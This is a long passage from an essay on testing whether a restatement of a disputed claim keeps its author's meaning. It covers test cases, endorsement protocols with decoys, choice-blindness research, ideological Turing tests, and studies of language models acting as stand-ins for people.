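| "Yes, ban alcohol too." | Keep the rule for now and try a harder example, such as sugar or salt. |
| "Alcohol is bad for you too, but I wouldn't ban it." | Return to the original position, because the speaker now needs a different reason for banning smoking. |

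The procedure works the same way for Ana. Her remark that the firm "knew people would get the wrong idea" suggests the rule that people lie when they say something they know will give others the wrong idea. When we ask her about the drill maker, she replies, "That's different. The law made them print it." This is like the cancer reply, so we narrow the rule to things people choose to say.

The next example should separate choosing to say something misleading from wanting to mislead. Suppose a drill maker is free to print any figure, and prints the standard test result because all its rivals do. It knows the figure will mislead buyers and wishes it wouldn't. If Ana says this firm lied, she cares whether it chose its statement, not whether it wanted to mislead. Her restatement could say that the firm *chose* to say something about the battery that it knew would give buyers a false belief, and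 the standard could quote her remark about the law in support.

If she says this firm didn't lie either, the reading with "wanted" becomes more likely, and we can ask her how the firm differs from the lamp maker. Either way, her explanation matters as much as her verdict, because two people can agree about a case for different reasons.

Gilbert also thinks the method can help with written arguments, even though the author can't answer questions. The analyst uses cases the author has already discussed and reads them charitably. If Ana had written a column excusing a chemist who printed a misleading figure because the law required it, the analyst could use that excuse as evidence of her rule.

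Using the procedure to check a restatement may give the speaker a view they didn't hold before. Gilbert points out that a speaker may have had no particular premise in mind. He wants to help people discuss their positions, so he doesn't mind if the speaker revises a position or both sides work out a new one together. But a rule that Ana settles on after five examples may not be what she meant when she first accused the firm, so her first answers should stay on record, separate from later changes. Gilbert supports the method with a few short examples, not an experiment, so it's unclear how often it would uncover a view and how often it would create one.

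### Asking each party the same question separately

Test cases can also be multiple-choice questions that each party answers alone. Liu and colleagues tested this approach in their August 2026 study of hidden disagreements. A model reads a conversation and writes a few questions about what the participants agreed to. If two participants choose different options, they may have a disagreement that the conversation didn't reveal. Because the options are fixed, no model has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

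The benchmark had 300 test conversations. Gemini-3-Flash played both simulated participants, using a written account of each one's goals, assumptions and private thoughts. GPT-5.4 then removed questions that were badly worded, repeated an earlier one, or concerned something the participants had already argued about openly. The table compares the models' F1 scores when they listed disagreements directly with their scores when they wrote questions.

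| Model | Listing disagreements | Writing questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview | 33.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.8% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.4% | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% |

Every model did better with questions, by 13.5 points on average. When GPT-5.4 also had the participants' goals, assumptions and private thoughts, its score rose to 84.4%. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to write better questions. The trained model, IoA-Prober-8B, scored 51.8%, which was not a statistically clear improvement on GPT-5.4.

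Unlike simulated participants, real people have no written set of beliefs to consult, so it is useful that Liu and colleagues also studied 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. Questions from IoA-Prober-8B uncovered an average of 2.89 confirmed hidden disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4's. A disagreement counted as confirmed if at least one participant considered it genuine. When all participants had to consider it genuine, the average for IoA-Prober-8B fell to 1.22. Liu and colleagues defend the looser rule because a hidden disagreement may be visible only to the person whose interpretation differs, but the stricter figure is still a useful lower estimate.

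Definitional disagreements, in which people use the same term for different things, made up only 24.2% of the planted cases and 18.1% of the confirmed cases from real meetings. In the meetings, people more often agreed on a goal but had different standards for deciding whether they had reached it (31.9%). Asking only about definitions would therefore miss most of the disagreements. Similarly, asking Ana and Ben only what they mean by "lied" could miss their disagreement about what the firm knew.

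The options a question offers can determine whether the answers show a disagreement. In one synthetic meeting, a product manager and a data scientist agree to "refresh the graph". The product manager means running the existing system on recent data, and the data scientist means changing how the system builds the graph. GPT-5.4's question offered each meaning and a third option that combined them, and both participants chose the third. IoA-Prober-8B's question made them choose between keeping the product's behaviour and changing how the graph represents events, and they gave different answers.

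A question for Ana and Ben could go wrong in the same way. If asked what makes a statement a lie, both might choose "the speaker knows it is false and that it will mislead people", because that describes a lie on either view. It's better to ask about each condition separately. One question could describe a statement that the speaker believes but knows will mislead people, and another could describe a true statement that the speaker thinks is false. The possible answers to each would be "a lie", "not a lie" and "can't say".

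Different answers to these questions would show only that Ana and Ben use the word differently. To show that a restatement is right, the answers must match predictions made from it beforehand. The people in the study also thought they agreed, whereas Ana and Ben know they don't, and each may choose whatever answer seems to help their side. Liu and colleagues warn against writing questions that create differences instead of revealing them, and suggest treating a split answer as a prompt for discussion.

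## Asking the parties to accept, correct or reject the restatement

Test cases and old remarks are indirect evidence of what Ana meant. If she is available, it is simpler to show her the restatement and ask whether it matches what she meant. But people sometimes endorse statements that reverse their own views, so how someone asks her matters a lot.

### Restating a view to its owner's satisfaction

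The best-known version of this check is advice for critics. In *Intuition Pumps*, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), Daniel Dennett gives four rules that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Critics should first restate their target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." They should then list points of agreement and mention anything they have learned from the target before criticising. In the short video lesson *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett admits that critics can't always get this reaction, but says they can try.

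Rapoport took the idea of restating an opponent's view from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Rogers described it in a 1952 article, reprinted as Rogers and Roethlisberger (1991), *Barriers and Gateways to Communication*. Under his rule for arguments, each person has to restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction" before giving an opinion. He also imagined a neutral group visiting two countries in a dispute. The group would summarise each country's views, rewrite the summary until that country agreed with it, and distribute both summaries widely. The procedure for Ana and Ben is close to this, with a language model in place of the group.

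Rogers's standard suits a restatement better than Dennett's because the parties need to find out what Ana meant, even if she put it badly. People may be most grateful for a version cleverer than anything they had in mind, which is fine for a critic who wants to argue with the best form of a view but doesn't establish what Ana meant.

Janier and Reed (2015), in *Towards a theory of close analysis for dispute mediation discourse*, explain that when mediators assert something, they are usually reformulating or summarising what a party has said. Mediators also ask people to clarify their positions, because a dispute often starts when two people use the same word with different meanings. In the training session that Janier and Reed analysed, Viv complains that her boss, Eric, questions everything she does. The mediator suggests that the two may have slightly different views of what a "Team Leader"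 and a "Number Two" should do.

A mediator's reformulation doesn't have to be faithful, however, because the aim is a solution that both sides can accept. Garcia (1991), in *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing*, studied recordings of hearings at a Californian mediation programme. She found that the way the hearings are organised limits when people can make accusations and denials, and leads them to use milder wording. Milder wording may help neighbours settle a quarrel, but changing "knew" to "may not have considered" in a restatement of Ana's charge would be wrong, even if it calmed everyone down.

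### What a party has authority over

Ana has special authority over what she meant because she may have had something in mind that she never said. If a restatement says the firm wanted to mislead buyers, and Ana replies that she never meant to accuse it of that, anyone who wants to overrule her needs strong evidence from her other remarks.

Her authority covers less than people might assume.

| Question | Can Ana settle it? |
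| --- | --- |
| What did she mean by "lied"? | Usually, though she can misremember or misunderstand her own usage. |
| What does "lie" mean in ordinary English? | No. Her usage is only a small part of the evidence. |
| Did the firm know that buyers would be wrong? | No. That depends on what people at the firm knew. |
| What did Ben mean? | No. He has the same authority over his claim as she has over hers. |
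| Why does she think the firm lied? | Only in part. |

The last answer may seem surprising, since people can be wrong about their own reasons. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* opens with the question of how accurately people explain their own choices, which it traces to a 1977 article by Nisbett and Wilson, "Telling more than we can know". Ana may sincerely say she suspects the firm because of its test conditions, when a bad experience with another company did more to convince her. But a restatement of her claim doesn't need to include her reasons, so she can be wrong about them and still be right about what she meant.

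Her endorsement can also conflict with other evidence. Suppose she accepts "the firm said something it believed was false", but she earlier said that her landlord lied by telling her something true. She may have skimmed the restatement, or she may have been speaking loosely about the landlord. Someone should remind her of the earlier remark and ask her about it, rather than assume that her latest answer is correct.

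It's harder to decide who has the authority to accept or reject a restatement when the party is a group. Rogers didn't know whether his method would work for people who speak as representatives. A spokesperson's approval shows only what one member takes the group to mean. If nobody who made the claim is available, other people on the same side can judge the restatement, but they don't have the same authority over it.

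### A protocol for endorsement

The protocol proposed below is meant to give Ana several chances to notice a mistake, and to show how strongly her approval indicates that the restatement keeps her meaning.

| Step | What it helps to prevent |
| --- | --- |
| Ana writes down what she meant before she sees any restatement. | The model's wording could replace her own memory of what she meant. |
| She judges each clause, and then the whole sentence. | She could approve the general idea and miss one wrong word. |
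| She can accept, edit or reject each clause, or answer "can't say". | If she could only say yes or no, she might accept something that is nearly right. |
| She also judges decoys, which come in random order with the intended restatements. | Nobody could distinguish careful approval from a habit of approving everything. |
| She doesn't see Ben's restatement until she has finished. | She could change her meaning in order to answer his. |
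| She answers again a week or so later, with the restatements in a new order. | A moment of inattention could decide the result. |

Ana can use the banned word "lied" in her note, because the note is meant to record her meaning. She might write, "They put ten hours in the advert and must have known that people wouldn't get it. I can't prove that, but I'd bet on it." It makes sense to hide the note from the restating model at first, so that it remains an independent check. If the first restatement fails, the note is probably the best material for a second attempt.

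Judging the restatement by clauses might then look like this:

| Clause | Ana's answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm fairly sure" | Accept |
| "the firm said something about the battery" | Accept |
| "that it knew" | Accept |
| "would leave buyers with a false belief" | Edit: "would make buyers expect more than they'd get" |

Her edit names the false belief without adding a number of hours, and her note supports it. The edited sentence still has to be checked against the ban list, because a party can easily put a banned word back in while editing. She should also judge the complete sentence, since clauses that are right individually can combine into a claim she never made.

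Ana should be told beforehand that some of the restatements are wrong on purpose, but not how many or which ones. Ideally, the person who shows them to her doesn't know either, because a pause or a change of tone could give the answer away. Ben shouldn't see the deliberately wrong ones, since he might remember one as something Ana believes.

Keeping Ben's restatement from Ana, and hers from him, also stops either restatement from influencing the other. Suppose Ben reads that Ana thinks the firm knew its figure would mislead buyers, and only then has to say what he meant by "it didn't lie". He doubts that the firm knew, so he may say he meant that it didn't know. His restatement would then directly deny hers, and a partly verbal dispute would look wholly substantive.

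If Ana accepts a clause one week and rejects it the next, the protocol hasn't settled that clause. She may have changed her mind or forgotten what she meant, and she can explain the change. Two identical answers don't prove the restatement is right either, because she might remember what she said before.

### People who defended reversed answers

Some of these precautions come from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave a paper survey to 160 people in a park. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news.

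The survey used a magic trick. A slip of paper with some of the statements on it covered part of the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of those statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. They also summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?"

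People corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of people accepted at least one reversal. Scientific American reports that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People were more likely to notice that a statement had been reversed when they had a stronger opinion about it, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than the rest. Those who did notice usually blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

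This is a serious problem for endorsement. Replacing "forbidden" with "permitted" changes the meaning more than replacing "knew" with "should have known", and the people in the park had expressed their views only minutes earlier. Ana's ability to explain at length why a restatement is right doesn't prove that she meant it, because people argued coherently for views they had just rejected.

However, the trick worked partly because it was so hard to suspect. The ratings were in people's own handwriting, and answers on paper don't normally change. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments with false survey answers. Participants corrected only 12% of them in one, which used a similar magic trick, and 41% in the other. People in the second experiment may have found an error more plausible because they were used to computers going wrong. This explanation is uncertain because the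 experiments also differed in other ways, including their instructions and the number of false answers.

If it is right, people should do better with restatements than with the clipboard. A restatement is openly someone else's wording, and Ana knows that some of the versions are wrong. She also has her own note to compare them with, which the people in the park didn't have.

People may also notice more than they report. In the original choice-blindness experiment, researchers swapped photographs of faces, and participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. It would therefore help to ask Ana how confident she is about each clause and to recheck any she accepts with doubts.

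### Agreeing out of politeness

Even if Ana notices a mistake, she may not mention it. The wording of a question can encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the session that Janier and Reed analysed, one mediator asks, "You think a joint meeting might be a good idea?" They point out that this question will probably get a "yes", while "How do you feel about a joint meeting?" would not push for one. "So you're saying that the firm knew, is that fair?" also pushes for a "yes". "What, if anything, does this get wrong?" is better because it makes pointing out a mistake a normal way to answer.

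Garcia reviews research on why this happens in ordinary conversation. People usually agree promptly and plainly but delay, soften or explain their disagreement, partly to show solidarity with the other person. So if Ana pauses and says, "Yes, I suppose, more or less," she may be politely rejecting the restatement. An interviewer who writes down only "accepted" doesn't record her hesitation. She may feel less pressure to agree on a form, but a form doesn't record the pause either, so it needs a space for doubts.

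In a similar practice called member checking, interviewers return a transcript, a summary or an interpretation to the person they interviewed and ask whether it is accurate. This can catch errors that only the interviewee would recognise, but it has the same weaknesses as an endorsement. A busy person may approve a long document without reading it closely, and someone who has changed their mind may correct what they said to fit what they now think. Interviewees can also confirm what they meant by a remark, but not whether the researcher has found a real pattern in thirty interviews.

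Short restatements and decoys deal with part of this problem. Ana has only a sentence to read, and if she is agreeing automatically, she will accept the decoys too.

### Improvements and strategic answers

Ana may sincerely approve a restatement that is better than what she meant. If the model adds that the firm stood to profit, she might reply that this is exactly her point, even though she had never thought of the profit. The restatement succeeds by Dennett's standard, but it gives Ana a new argument and presents it as one she already had.

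One solution is to ask her two questions about each clause, "Is this what you meant when you said that the firm lied?" and "Do you agree with it now?" If she answers no and then yes, the clause belongs in a revised claim, with a date. Her note helps when she isn't sure, though she may have thought about profit without mentioning it there. Some decoys should also be attractive improvements on the original claim, because a party who rejects every crude mistake may still accept a flattering one.

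Ana might also reject a faithful restatement for strategic reasons. "The firm lied" is easy to say and hard to refute while its meaning is unclear. Once the restatement says that the firm *knew* buyers would be wrong, Ben can ask how she knows that, so she might prefer to keep the accusation vague. She could also accept a restatement weaker than what she meant, such as "the figure left buyers with a false belief", because it is easy to prove.

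To make this harder, the protocol can ask for a reason with each rejection. Ana could edit the clause, or describe a case in which her claim would be true and the restatement false. An objection like "It's not only about what they knew, because they also had a choice" is useful because someone can test it. If she only repeats "That's not what I meant", there is nothing to test, but the restatement may still be unfaithful, since she may be struggling to put her meaning into words. The result for that claim should be "unresolved".

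It also helps if Ana answers before anyone tells her what the restatement would imply for the dispute. Fear can distort answers as much as ambition can. John Gabarro, in a commentary printed with Rogers and Roethlisberger's article, thinks they were too optimistic about how readily people open up to a good listener. He points out that an employee may distrust a manager for fear of reprisal. If Ana worked for the firm, she might accept the mildest restatement because it was the safest. She would need to know who would see her answers, and to be able to withdraw the claim instead of endorsing a false version of it.

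### Ratings of summaries of public deliberations

People have already judged many model-written texts meant to represent opinions. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, drafted statements for small groups from their members' written opinions and revised them after the members criticised the drafts. The statements were meant to express common ground, so approving one was different from endorsing it as a restatement of one's own view. People can support a group statement as a reasonable compromise even if it isn't what any of them originally meant.

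*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied a question closer to this one. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions on topics such as tariffs, tipping and compulsory vaccination. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, which varied in size.

Then 4,500 other people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the same question before rating the summary from 1 to 5. They rated how far it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with another summary. Writing an opinion first resembles Ana's note, but the models never saw the raters' opinions. A high rating therefore showed that a summary of other people's views happened to cover the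 rater's view too, not that a model had correctly restated what the rater wrote.

The researchers gave the same opinions and summaries to judge models, whose scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings. The correlation was around 0.30 to 0.35 for the better models on whether the summary reflected the rater's perspective, and none of these models exceeded 0.4 on any question. DeliberationJudge, a small model the researchers trained on 3,600 of the human responses, had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with the remaining responses, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

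These figures are hard to interpret because nobody rated the same summary twice. Some of the mismatch may come from people who would have given a different number a week later. DeliberationJudge also ranked the five summarising models in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for how well the models represented the raters. But with five models, a random order would match at least that well about 18% of the time.

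The study also looked at minority opinions on two of its questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. This time the summaries drew on the opinions being scored. For every summarising model, the opinions of people who said "yes" got lower scores for representation than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because of how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 equals about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale.

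They also used embeddings to find unusual opinions automatically. One person thought tariffs were good for public discussion because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Across all ten questions, such opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, while randomly chosen groups differed by only about 0.001. Few of the people whose opinions were unusual by this measure had described themselves as in a minority.

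DeliberationJudge produced all of these minority scores, and no human ratings confirm the gap. The summaries may have left out unusual views, or the judge may have been worse at detecting them when they were there. Both possibilities are a concern for Ana, whose use of "lied" is unusual. But we can't assume the gap would be the same size in her case, because a summary of hundreds of opinions has to leave things out, while a restatement of one claim doesn't.

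### When a party accepts some of the decoys

Suppose Ana made ten claims during the dispute. For each one, she judges a decoy and an intended restatement, which the restater believes is faithful. She accepts 9 of the 10 intended restatements and 4 of the 10 decoys.

Her approval is only moderate evidence, because she accepts intended restatements 2.25 times as often as decoys (0.9 / 0.4). Without the decoys, her acceptance of 9 out of 10 intended restatements would look excellent. Her rejections are stronger evidence, since she rejects decoys six times as often as intended restatements (0.6 / 0.1).

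What her answer to a new restatement shows also depends on how likely it was to be faithful in the first place. If that probability was p, then after she accepts it the probability is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.4(1 − p))

For a rejection, 0.1 and 0.6 take the place of 0.9 and 0.4.

| Probability before asking | After she accepts | After she rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 50% | 69% | 14% |
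| 80% | 90% | 40% |

The calculation assumes that the model's real mistakes are about as easy to spot as the decoys. If the decoys are cruder, her approval is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Also, with only ten decoys, her true rate of accepting them could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. At the upper end, her approval would be almost no evidence that the restatement keeps her meaning.

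It is therefore worth looking at which decoys she accepted:

| Kind of decoy | Accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Ben's sense of the word | 0 of 3 |
| "Knew" dropped or weakened | 1 of 3 |
| Certainty changed | 2 of 2 |
| One figure turned into a general habit | 1 of 2 |

In this invented result, Ana seems to notice when someone gives her the wrong sense of "lied", but not when someone misstates how sure she is. There are too few decoys of each kind to be confident. A sensible next step would be to ask her directly how certain she is about each claim, and to show her a few more decoys that drop "knew", because her disagreement with Ben depends on that word.

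The intended restatement she rejected should also be checked. If her edit fits the note she wrote beforehand, the restatement was probably wrong and she was right to reject it. She would then have accepted all nine faithful restatements and four of the eleven wrong ones.

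## Using stand-ins when the parties cannot be asked

Ana can read a decoy and explain what is wrong with it, but many parties can't be asked to do this. James's campers died long ago, whoever wrote an anonymous post may be impossible to trace, and a petition may have 40,000 signers, too many people to ask. In such cases, someone else has to stand in for the party and judge the restatement.

The petition is the easiest of these cases, because the checker can ask a random sample of the signers. If 60% of them accept one restatement of "the firm lied" and the other 40% accept only a different one, the petition has no single meaning, and each group needs its own restatement. When an author is dead or anonymous, there is nobody to ask, so the checker has to choose among three kinds of stand-in.

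| Stand-in | What it can know | What it usually can't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who hold the same view | How their side argues and which claims it accepts | Whether this party used the word as they do |
| Scholars of the text | The author's other uses of the word, the usage of the time, and whom the author was answering | What the author meant but never wrote down |
| A model that plays the party | Whatever is in its prompt, plus general patterns from its training | Where the party departed from those patterns |

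### The ideological Turing test

Researchers have mostly studied stand-ins who hold the same view as the missing party. In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, a person states a view they reject, and people who hold that view judge the statement. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tried this with British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. A separate group of 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then rated how far they agreed with the reasons, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ten people from each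 side rated each reason, without knowing which side its writer was on.

Brand and colleagues defined a pass in two ways. Under the relative definition, an imitation passed if a view's holders rated it at least as high as the average rating they gave to genuine arguments for that view, rounded to the nearest whole point. Under the absolute definition, it passed if they chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

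| View being imitated | Average for genuine arguments | Average for imitations | Relative pass rate | Absolute pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| For Remain | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| For Leave | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

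Genuine arguments had the higher average in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates show surprising success or surprising failure. It would help to know how many genuine arguments reach the same threshold, since some of them must fall below their own average. Editing also helped the imitations, because the researchers put every argument into the first person and cut sarcasm and insults before anyone rated them.

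The second row shows that a group can judge its own view poorly. Non-vegans gave genuine arguments against veganism an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, so an imitation passed even if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. They agreed slightly more with arguments *for* veganism (4.55). Presumably, many people who eat meat have never needed an argument for doing so. Before using a group as stand-ins for Ben, someone should check that its members disagree with Ana.

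### Democrats and Republicans imitating each other

Agreeing with an argument is different from believing its writer is sincere. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study, with data from 2019, that tested whether readers believed writers were sincere. In it, 902 Democrats and Republicans were asked to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". The openings were assigned at random, so about half the writers were pretending. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers earned a bonus for convincing most of their readers, and readers earned one for guessing correctly.

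Readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fakes, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party. They called too many statements real, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were no better than moderates at writing fakes or at spotting them.

However, a statistical classifier told the fakes from the real statements about 70% of the time, and a later version did better. People on Ana's side could likewise accept a set of restatements that all share a fault readers don't notice.

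Other versions of the test might be harder to pass. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose ObamaCare. A commenter on the article objects that anyone can type "I am a Republican", and that Turing's judges could ask questions. Questions would probably expose more fakes, but you can't question a restatement either, so a test with fixed texts is closer to the task here.

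A 1972 experiment found more exaggeration. Robyn Dawes and two colleagues asked students who were "hawks" or "doves" about the Vietnam War to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements about their own side. According to the psychologist Clark McCauley, quoted in EconLog (2013), hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves.

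McCauley concludes that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while hawks exaggerated only weakly. Judging by the counts alone, even the difference between 16 and 11 could easily be due to chance, so his conclusion must depend on more detailed data. The baseline matters more for restatements, because hawks rejected over a quarter of the statements other hawks had written for them. One stand-in's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a restatement is wrong.

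### A restatement that suits everyone except Ana

To pass Brand and colleagues' test, a person must give a reason that a random sample of the other side would agree with. They chose this standard because they wanted to know whether people are familiar with the range of reasons their opponents give. But passing only shows that a text is typical of a side, while a restatement has to fit one party's use of the disputed word.

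Suppose 100 other customers also say that the firm lied. Most of them assume that the firm knew its battery lasted six hours, and they would accept this sentence:

"I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it believed was false."

Ana would reject it, because her charge doesn't depend on whether the firm believed its figure. Suppose 80 of the customers use "lied" in the usual sense and 20 use it as Ana does, and that people accept a restatement in their own sense 90% of the time and one in the other sense 20% of the time. Then 76 customers accept the sentence above, and only 34 accept the faithful restatement. Asking 10,000 customers would measure these acceptance rates more precisely but would still favor the wrong restatement.

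It is better to choose stand-ins by how they use the word than by which side they are on. Ana once said her landlord lied by telling her something true about the paint. If we describe that case to the customers, perhaps 18 of the 20 who use "lie" as she does will say the landlord lied, along with 8 of the other 80.

| People asked | Accept the faithful restatement | Accept the one in the usual sense |
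| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 customers | 34% | 76% |
| The 26 who say the landlord lied | 68% | 42% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how informative one well-chosen question can be. The remark about the landlord now accounts for most of the result, so it can't also count as separate evidence from a substitution test. Stand-ins also shouldn't be selected for agreeing with the restatement's predictions, because they would be likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. If an anonymous author left only the sentence "the firm lied", there is no basis for selecting stand-ins, and they can only report how people usually use the word.

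### Scholars and other informed readers

A scholar can search the author's books or letters for more remarks like the one about the landlord, such as places where the author applies the disputed word to other cases, refuses to apply it, or complains that a critic has misunderstood it. A scholar may also know that the word has changed meaning since the author wrote, which people who hold the same view today could easily miss.

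No experiment seems to have directly tested scholars as judges of restatements. The nearest evidence compares judges who know a person with judges who don't. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of that person, all based on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The volunteer and the imitations answered 30 everyday questions and 30 opinion questions. Seven friends of at least three years and five strangers then ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The strangers had only a basic profile covering work, education and demographic details.

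The friends put the volunteer's real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers put some imitations first at least as often as the real answer, and clearly preferred one that retrieved old messages but had no training on the volunteer's style. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer answered "Big cities" and gave a reason. The imitation's answer favoured big cities but also mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. That answer is plausible for people in general, so it is hard for a stranger to rule out.

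One volunteer and twelve judges are too few to show how large the difference usually is. The friends may also have recognised the volunteer's style rather than the opinions. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends played a game in which one had to tell another from an impersonator in a text chat. Afterwards, most groups mentioned vocabulary, punctuation and signs of personality, but rarely values or preferences. Friends picked the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is close to guessing, although the rules barred questions that would have revealed the answer immediately.

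A scholar could make the same mistake by preferring a restatement that sounds like the author, so all the restatements and decoys should be in the same plain style. Scholars should also quote the passage that supports each verdict, so that others can check whether that passage concerns the disputed word.

Another risk of relying on experts is that a scholar who has published an interpretation has a reason to approve a restatement that agrees with it. Knowing a debate well also may not help someone represent the other side's view. In Brand and colleagues' study, people who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and on veganism they were less likely to pass by the absolute criterion. The participants were not scholars and were reporting their own habits, but the results are a reason to test experts with decoys like everyone else.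 It also makes sense to ask scholars from rival schools separately, because if they accept the same restatement for different reasons, those reasons may show which parts of it the text supports.

### Models that play the party

A model can read everything an author published and judge hundreds of restatements, but it is harder to establish whether its judgement resembles the author's.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a useful definition of a good stand-in. They trained models to take a member's place in group deliberations like those run with the Habermas Machine. A stand-in doesn't have to use the same words as the person, they argue, but it has to lead to an equivalent outcome. They measure how far it falls short as

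max over τ and Q of L(E[Q | π*, τ], E[Q | π̃, τ])

Here π* is how the real people behave and π̃ is how the group behaves with stand-ins. The decision procedure is τ, Q gives the value of an outcome to each person, E is an average over possible outcomes, and L measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, so a stand-in that works under only one procedure can't do well.

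A model playing Ana should accept and reject the same restatements she would, but it doesn't need to copy her tone. It should also give its reasons, because it can reach her verdict by accident. For example, if it rejects a restatement that gives the usual sense of "lied" only because the sentence is clumsy, it would accept a smoother version that Ana would still reject.

The largest test of models that imitate particular people had discouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions about their background, personality and decisions. They then asked the people and their "digital twins" the same questions in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from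 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than random answers score, and twins given the full record were barely more accurate than twins given fourteen facts such as age, education and party. The correlations, which show whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher ones, improved more with the full record but stayed low. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires. Low average error didn't show that a model was imitating an individual, because many models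 stayed close to how people score in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only in some cases.

Ana uses "lied" differently from most people, so a model that plays the typical accuser would probably accept the wrong restatement. Including what she has said about lying in the prompt might help, because her remark about her landlord directly concerns the disputed word, whereas the questions in Peng and colleagues' record were often very different from those in the new studies.

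Imitation in conversation may be easier. Wellyanto and colleagues also built an impersonator of the paper's lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of 434,085 messages. His friends and colleagues chose the model over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author over the model in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. Even a convincing impersonator might still misstate what the author meant by a word, since the judges had other cues to rely on.

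A stand-in has to react to a text as the party would. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models read a post and a reply, then answered as the person who wrote the post whether the reply had changed their view. Half of the 6,032 replies had done so. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, was wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its agreement with the posters was 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

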